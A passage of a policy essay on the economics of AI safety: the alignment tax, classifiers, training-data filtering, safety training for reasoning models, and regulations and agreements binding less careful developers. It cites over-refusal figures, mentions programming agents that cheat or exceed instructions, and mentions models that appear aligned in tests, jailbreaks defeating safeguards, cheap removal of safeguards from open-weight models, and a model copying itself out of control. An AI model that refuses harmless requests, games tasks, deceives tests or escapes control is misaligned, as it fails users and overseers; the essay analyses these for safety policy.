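In the Mythos trial, the main shortage was of people to check and repair flaws. At the pace of 2026, an extra month of lead would have brought about 100 more open-source patches, or 2% of the flaws reported by November. Doubling the monthly rate of repairs would have added that many patches every month, without anyone building a more capable model. When Anthropic announced that it was expanding Glasswing, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes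 installed. Outsiders can test a developer's claim to be racing for the sake of defence by looking at how soon it gives defenders access and how much it spends on repairs.

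## Making safety cheap enough for laggards to adopt

A leader has less to defend against if its followers' systems are safer. Followers may skip safeguards that are expensive, so one remedy is to make safeguards cheaper. This doesn't require anyone to work out which developer is the least careful or force it to do anything.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, which some papers call the safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites Christiano's 2019 account, which compares the cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values with that of deploying an equivalent unaligned one. Christiano saw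 two ways to deal with the tax. Developers can accept it, perhaps after agreeing that they all will, or researchers can reduce it. *Alignment Tax* points out that if the tax fell to zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system.

Making a model safer can take money and time, weaken its performance and lose the developer customers. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post by an OpenAI researcher from around the start of 2023, discusses InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Its rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, though OpenAI could later do the same for a new model in three. Lost performance can also be measured by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safe model has to attempt every task twice to match an unsafe one, the alignment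 tax is 100%.

Customers may leave because of any of these drawbacks. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those two became more widely used, although other differences may explain this. According to the post, even a 10% loss of performance could be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

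Most of the cost of developing safety measures doesn't depend on the size of the model, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. A $10 million safety programme, for example, would have cost Z.ai almost a tenth of its 2025 revenue but would hardly matter to OpenAI.

### When a developer adopts a measure

A developer that considers only its own interests adopts a safety measure if

cost of the measure < private loss it avoids + penalty it avoids

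The cost includes all four parts of the alignment tax. The private loss is what the developer itself expects to lose without the measure, excluding harm to others.

Suppose a company has annual revenue of $5 billion and would lose $10 billion in a serious accident. A measure that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $100 million to the company. The company will adopt the measure if it costs 1% of revenue, or $50 million, but not if it costs 5%, or $250 million. A penalty of more than $150 million for going without the measure would make the company adopt it even at the higher price.

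If the accident would cost the rest of the world $1 trillion, the same percentage point is worth $10 billion to other people, 40 times the price of the expensive version. Making the measure cheaper gets them this protection even if the company cares nothing about them.

The company acts on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. If it thinks the measure lowers the chance of an accident by only a tenth of a percentage point, it values the measure at $10 million and refuses even the cheap version. It would adopt the measure only if the cost fell below 0.2% of revenue. A developer that underestimates the danger to itself will therefore adopt a measure only at a much lower cost than a developer that understands the danger would accept.

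### Checking requests and answers

Anthropic has greatly reduced the cost of classifiers, which are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and raised the share of ordinary conversations in which the model refused to answer by 0.38 percentage points. That version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these drawbacks limited its use.

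The newer version first screens every exchange with a probe, a simple test that reuses calculations the model makes anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more computing and reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all the test questions.

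Such a saving could easily change a developer's decision. Suppose the company in the example spends half its revenue on running its models, and classifiers would lower its risk by one percentage point. It would reject the first version, which would cost about $590 million a year in computing, but adopt the newer one, which would cost $25 million.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that copied the method would also have to build, test and update the classifiers. Other safeguards are still expensive. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its most capable training runs takes roughly 20% more computing.

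### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They searched the training data for words such as "pathogen" and passed any document with at least two such words to a small classifier. The word search cleared more than 90% of the documents, which left few for the classifier to process.

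Filtering used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. It took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models and found no loss of unrelated abilities. Those models were small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, so filtering could affect a frontier model differently. A developer that sells to biologists might also lose customers if its model knew less about viruses.

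Filtering training data suits open-weight models better than classifiers do, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed material, while other built-in safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied or they found through a search tool. The developer also has to filter the data before training starts, so the method can't help a company that builds on someone else's finished model.

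### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Teaching them to refuse dangerous requests costs little money but can make them much worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses, which took less than 15 minutes on eight chips. When those responses were short, standard refusals, the model's average score on science and mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%.

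Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training weakened a model's reasoning because the training text was unlike the model's own. When they had the model restate the safety examples in its own words before training on them, it kept much more of its reasoning ability.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly. When part of a change that improved safety would have worsened reasoning, they removed that part and kept the rest.

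The table shows some of the results. The papers used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row or between rows from the same paper.

| Paper and method | Parameters | Reasoning score before → after | Safety score before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, short refusals | 32 billion | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, refusals with longer reasoning | 32 billion | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
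| Xie and colleagues, short refusals | 7 billion | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, the same refusals reworded | 7 billion | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, combined training | 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

On a model with 14 billion parameters, the combined method even raised the reasoning score slightly, from 73.4 to 73.8. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

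That seems too optimistic, because the combined training appears to have replaced some of the loss in reasoning with unnecessary refusals. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests chosen to look harmful, and after the combined training it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. The reasoning score in the table appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals because they send fewer such requests, but a company could still lose customers over the refusals that remain.

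### When safety improves the product

Sometimes the alignment tax is negative, meaning that a company would want the safety work even without any danger. In an early example, people preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large, because GPT-3 hadn't been trained to help them. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that this comparison didn't account for the usefulness lost when a model refuses legitimate requests.

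Something similar probably applies to AI agents today. A programming agent that cheats on its task or exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe.

Companies already have good reason to do safety research that improves their products. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and charities to support research that reduces large-scale risks but does little for the product. For example, a company has little commercial reason to pay for a test that detects deception in rare circumstances, so outside funding is more likely to produce work that wouldn't otherwise be done.

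### How a measure reaches a laggard

Publishing a safety method mainly saves other developers the cost of inventing and testing it. Anthropic published its classifier designs. O'Brien and colleagues went further and released their code, data and models, so another developer can start with a working filter. This should help small companies most, since development costs weigh more heavily on them.

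Even free tools reach only developers who look for them, but defaults could reach the others. If widely used training software filtered out dangerous material by default, a developer in a hurry might well leave the filter on. A developer that wanted the material could still get it, but only by deliberately turning the filter off.

Customers can also create demand for safety, but mostly for safeguards that protect them. A bank has reason to choose an agent that resists hijacking, because the bank would lose money in an attack. It gains much less from a model that refuses to help strangers make a pathogen, and may object if those safeguards also block its own staff.

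There is some evidence that firms with low safety grades adopt safety methods. DeepSeek got an F from the Future of Life Institute, but its January 2025 technical report on the R1 model, quoted by Huang and colleagues, describes an extra round of training to improve "helpfulness and harmlessness". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published work on similar training, so DeepSeek could build on it.

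The result was poor. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that automatically generated jailbreaks against R1 succeeded every time. The same round of training was also meant to refine the model's reasoning, so DeepSeek may have wanted it mainly to improve the product. R1 is an old model, and this one case can't show whether lower costs would persuade DeepSeek to add safeguards that don't also make its models more useful.

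Others have since made R1, an open-weight model, safer. Sun and colleagues applied their method to the full model, using 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. The share of test cases in which the model's reasoning dealt properly with the danger rose from 38% to 73%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. One co-author works at Alibaba, another company with a low grade. This suggests that people at such companies are working on the problem, but it doesn't show that Alibaba uses the method in its products.

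### Developers and users who want to do harm

Lower costs can help a developer short of money, and good free tools can help one that knows little about safety. Neither helps much with someone who wants a catastrophe, because that person sees no value in preventing one. For people who modify open-weight models, the important cost is that of removing a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering of training data as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but estimates that reversing it would cost less than $100.

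Guest and colleagues point out that better alignment can make a hostile developer more dangerous. A government that wanted an AI system for mass surveillance would benefit from alignment research, because the system would obey more reliably and be less likely to cause an accident that harmed the government. Research on classifiers and data filtering carries less of this risk than research on making models obey.

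### Why cheaper computing may not buy safety

Governments could also try to help laggards by making computing cheaper, in the hope that they would spend some of it on safety. Jensen and colleagues model developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. If a developer uses Xp units on performance and Xs on safety, its performance is

p = B × Xp^β

and its safety is

s = A × Xs^α ÷ p^θ

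A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β determine how quickly the results improve with more computing. As in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, the chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s). The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large alignment tax.

Better performance makes a developer more likely to win the race, so developers spend part of any saving on performance. When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes them less safe if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 when α and β are both 0.5.

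For example, suppose a developer has a 20% risk of causing a disaster and doubles its computing for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its risk falls to about 17%. If θ is 2, its risk rises to about 26%, and keeping it at 20% would require quadrupling the computing for safety while doubling the computing for performance.

Cheaper computing is a much less reliable remedy than a cheaper classifier, because the classifier lowers only the cost of safety. A government could subsidise computing only for safety work, but checking how a company used the chips might be hard.

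In the model, a modest subsidy for a single developer can backfire too, lowering overall safety because the other developers cut corners to keep up. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety.

In the model, giving a modest subsidy to a developer that takes safety seriously is reliably the right choice only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and its rival greatly underestimates how difficult safety is. It isn't reliably right when every developer adds to the risk, which is when careless followers matter most. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by computer for many combinations of values but didn't prove them mathematically, and nobody knows the real value of θ.

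### The dangerous valley

A safety measure can also backfire by making a system just safe enough to release, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Developers won't release a system that is very likely to ruin them, and a very safe system does little harm. At levels of safety between these two, release is a good bet for the developer but a bad one for everybody else. Guest and colleagues call this range the dangerous valley.

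Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and bring the world as a whole $10 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and the world $1 trillion. The table shows what each could expect from a release.

| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | World's expected result | Does the developer release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −$1 billion | −$190 billion | No |
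| 5% | +$0.5 billion | −$40 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | +$0.95 billion | +$5 billion | Yes |

The valley covers risks between 1%, above which a release harms the world on balance, and 10%, above which the developer won't release the system. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% leaves the world worse off, because the developer now releases a system it would otherwise have kept back. Reducing the risk further to 0.5% would make the release worthwhile for everyone.

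A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues warn that a system may appear aligned in tests when it is not, and that unexpected jailbreaks may defeat a safeguard. A cheap, well-known safeguard could make a developer overconfident, especially if it copied the safeguard without the testing the original developer did.

The valley is mainly a problem with developers that would otherwise hold a system back. Cheap safeguards are therefore more clearly beneficial for the least careful developers, if they are willing to use them, than for moderately careful ones. For the moderately careful, Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release when the remaining risk is too high for society.

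## Rules and agreements that raise the minimum

Only developers that want safeguards will adopt cheaper ones. A binding minimum standard sets a level of care that every developer must meet, with a penalty that makes ignoring it more expensive than complying.

### How a minimum standard works

In the earlier example, two careful developers score 3 each, but if only one is careful, it scores 0 and its careless rival scores 4. Each developer gains a point by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and score 1. If a regulator imposes an expected fine of more than one point for carelessness, each does better by being careful, and both score 3.

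The fine changes the behaviour of a developer that would otherwise do too little on safety. It also means that a developer that wanted to be careful no longer has to fear that its rival will undercut it. Both are better off than without the rule, so a company can sincerely ask for a law that binds itself.

A standard can raise the minimum only if it covers every developer that could undercut the others and somebody detects breaches. The penalty also has to make up for the breaches that nobody detects. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed twice what a developer gains from a breach, and if they catch a tenth, it must exceed ten times the gain.

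Penalties can easily be too small to deter a company. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their models down. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, puts the bill's maximum fine at about $20 million a day and calls that highly affordable for a company that would otherwise have to stop serving its model. A court order to shut the model down would matter more.

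### When the rule misses some developers

Suppose the rule binds only one of the two developers. That developer has to be careful and scores 0, while its careless rival scores 4. The regulated developer scored 1 before the rule existed, so it has reason to oppose the rule, or to move somewhere the rule doesn't apply if the move itself would take less than a point off its score.

American controls on chip exports have the same problem, though they aren't a safety standard. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese developers could rent computing on restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

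A rule that applies wherever a company sells its product gives the company less reason to relocate to avoid it. Such a rule has less effect on a developer that gives its model away.

### Whom the current rules bind

American and European laws identify the most advanced models partly by the number of calculations used to train them.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it binds | Who is outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
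| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation, plus testing, security, risk reduction and incident reports for models with "systemic risk" | Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market; the stricter duties normally start at 10^25 operations | Models trained with less computing, unless the European Commission designates them; military systems |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the company must follow, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers that train above 10^26 operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Z.ai and Moonshot, and probably DeepSeek and Mistral |
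| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Largely the same companies | Largely the same companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six companies, voluntarily | Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot |
| China's rules | Registration, security assessment before launch, labels on AI-generated content | Services offered to the public in China | Models used only in research or offered only abroad |

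On paper, the EU's rules have the widest coverage. They apply to Mistral, which is based in the EU, and to xAI and the Chinese developers if they offer their models in Europe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, €15 million would be more than a tenth of 2025 revenue, though a fine could be hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

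The thresholds favour developers that catch up with less compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that training took about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6 × 10^24 for Moonshot's similarly capable Kimi K2.5, so Grok 4 is above the American and European thresholds and Kimi K2.5 is below both. The European Commission could close this gap by designating models below its threshold.

California's law also lets each company write most of the standard it has to meet. A company can comply by following its own lax framework, so the law does more to make developers honest than careful. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

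The White House accord is even weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company can choose both. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

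Among the five companies with the lowest safety grades, only xAI takes part in the accord, through its owner SpaceX. Under the two invented conversions from grades to risk, the five graded companies that signed would account for 39% or 21% of the nine companies' total risk. Even if the accord halved each signatory's risk, the total would fall by only about 19% or 11%. These figures probably understate the accord's reach, because the conversions assume equally capable models and most signatories have more capable ones.

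China's rules bind Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot at home but don't explicitly cover extreme risks. A company that publishes a model's parameters also can't make people abroad follow Chinese rules when they use the model.

These rules do little about people who remove safeguards from open-weight models. European Commission guidance generally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that. The rules are also unlikely to deter people who steal models, since they are already breaking the law, and armed forces are largely exempt.

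### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026, is the main attempt at a national minimum. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties depending on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

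The bill covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, so, like California's law, it would miss developers that catch up using less compute. thezvi objects that the bill doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level. Enforcement would depend on a single official at the Commerce Department, and the states couldn't step in if that official wasn't interested.

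The original bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, so it would have set a maximum as well as a minimum. On 19 November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text isn't out yet. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, hasn't agreed to the changes.

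Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

Legislators can also lower a minimum. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's view that the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. The old law was mainly about discrimination, and the lawsuits may not have caused the change. Still, xAI, which had a low safety grade, had a reason to fight the law and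 the money to do it.

### The US–China dialogue

No American law can bind a laboratory that operates only in China, so covering every developer would need an international agreement. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is meant to include an exchange of testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

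After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI shouldn't launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account is less specific. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

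None of this sets a minimum for developers, but an incident channel would help with detection, which any later agreement would need. Shared testing methods could help the two countries agree on what counts as a breach.

### How smallpox ended

Smallpox is the classic example of a solved weakest-link problem. By the 1960s most rich countries had eliminated the disease, but travellers could bring it back, so these countries had to keep vaccinating. Their safety depended on the countries with the least control over the virus. When the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox was still established in about 30 countries and killed roughly two million people a year.

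Penalties would have achieved little, because the remaining countries wanted to be rid of smallpox and mainly lacked money, vaccine and trained staff. Other countries supplied these. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor led the campaign for its first ten years. Health workers searched for cases and vaccinated the people around each one, so they could stop the virus without vaccinating everybody. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

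The campaign against smallpox cost about $300 million, of which foreign donors paid roughly $100 million. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself against the disease, so it could have paid for the entire campaign and recovered the money in about two years. Blomquist and colleagues call states in this position a "privileged group", because they gain enough from a public good to provide it even if nobody else contributes.

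With AI, a leading country might likewise find it cheaper to give laggards free security audits, testing tools and classifiers than to defend itself against their models indefinitely. The eradication of smallpox also shows that bitter rivals can cooperate against a shared danger.

But a developer can profit from skipping tests, whereas no country profited from its smallpox outbreaks. An unsafe model can also be harder to detect than smallpox, which causes a visible rash, because the model may pass every test. The smallpox campaign could end once the virus was gone, but each new generation of AI can bring new dangers. Sharing vaccine didn't make the countries that received it stronger rivals, but some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues therefore warn of a tension between sharing that research and limiting the spread of dangerous abilities.

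Help alone couldn't remove the risk from people who kept the smallpox virus. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a research laboratory, and died. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and only two official collections remain, in the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union had donated more vaccine than any other country, yet Alibekov says it also produced smallpox as a weapon. Others would likewise have to constrain an AI developer that benefits from the danger.

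### Sharing the winnings

An agreement can also make winning the race less valuable, which gives developers less reason to cut corners. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give a large share of any extraordinary profits from advanced AI to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

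Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d measure how developers regard the donation. At d = 0 they value it as much as winning themselves, and at d = 1 they consider it as bad as a catastrophe. The clause multiplies their enmity, e, by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

If all the developers know each other's capability, the leader's safety without a clause is its lead, ∆, divided by their enmity, e. Suppose ∆ is 0.3, e is 1 and d is 0.4. Without the clause, the leader's system has a 30% chance of being safe. If all the developers pledge half the prize, their enmity falls to 0.625 and the chance of safety rises to 48%. If they pledge 80%, the leader chooses complete safety, and its expected result rises from 0.30 to 0.68. The leader gains because a smaller prize that it is certain to enjoy is worth more to it than a 30% chance of the full prize.

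Developers have more to gain from the clause in a more dangerous race. If they have to decide before anyone knows who is ahead, with e = 1 and µ = 1, the paper's formula implies that two developers would gain from pledging the whole prize if d were below 0.83. With five developers, the limit rises to 0.97, so they would gain even if they considered the donations almost as bad as a catastrophe.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so the least careful developer could block it by refusing. A developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe would also see the pledge as a loss with no benefit. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise. The clause therefore works better against low safety effort caused by competition than against poor judgement or bad intent.

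### Agreeing on a response in advance

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and include little on how several companies and governments would respond to one together. Everybody benefits from preparing for this, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down or keep staff and equipment ready, so too few do it.

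Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Good plans could earn a company government contracts or access to public computing. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

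A register could make the leading companies' conditional promises to pause more useful, because each company would have to state what would trigger or end a pause and could see what the others had promised. But a company that would lose $500 million by pausing won't do so to avoid forfeiting a $100 million bond. And no register can make a hostile or distant developer file an honest plan, so the proposal would mainly help developers already willing to cooperate.

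### Objections to binding rules

Current rules put the most duties on large American companies, including the three with the highest safety grades, so critics are partly right that the rules bind careful developers but not reckless ones. However, the rules also apply to Meta and xAI, and several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Governments can also regulate what a reckless developer needs from others, such as chips, rented computing and websites that host models. This would affect some developers that ignore the law.

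Minimum standards are harder to apply to open-weight models. thezvi argues that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophic risks. If that is right, a standard has to apply before publication, at least to the most dangerous models, and some developers will see this as an attack on open models in general.

Another worry is that rules entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses. Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies, but such an exemption could miss a developer like Z.ai, which built one of the strongest open-weight models on a small revenue. A threshold based on what a model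 can do would cover Z.ai without burdening the many small firms whose models aren't dangerous. Governments could pay for the capability tests, as donors paid for vaccines.

Rules might also cause a country's developers to lose their lead to foreign rivals. Trump gave this as a reason for his reluctance to add new guardrails, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The risk depends on the rule. An incident report takes a few days' work, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants every frontier developer to wait would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. But slowing the leader may slow the followers that learn from it. A country can also require foreign developers to meet the same standard before they sell there, which protects its own companies from being undercut at home but not abroad.
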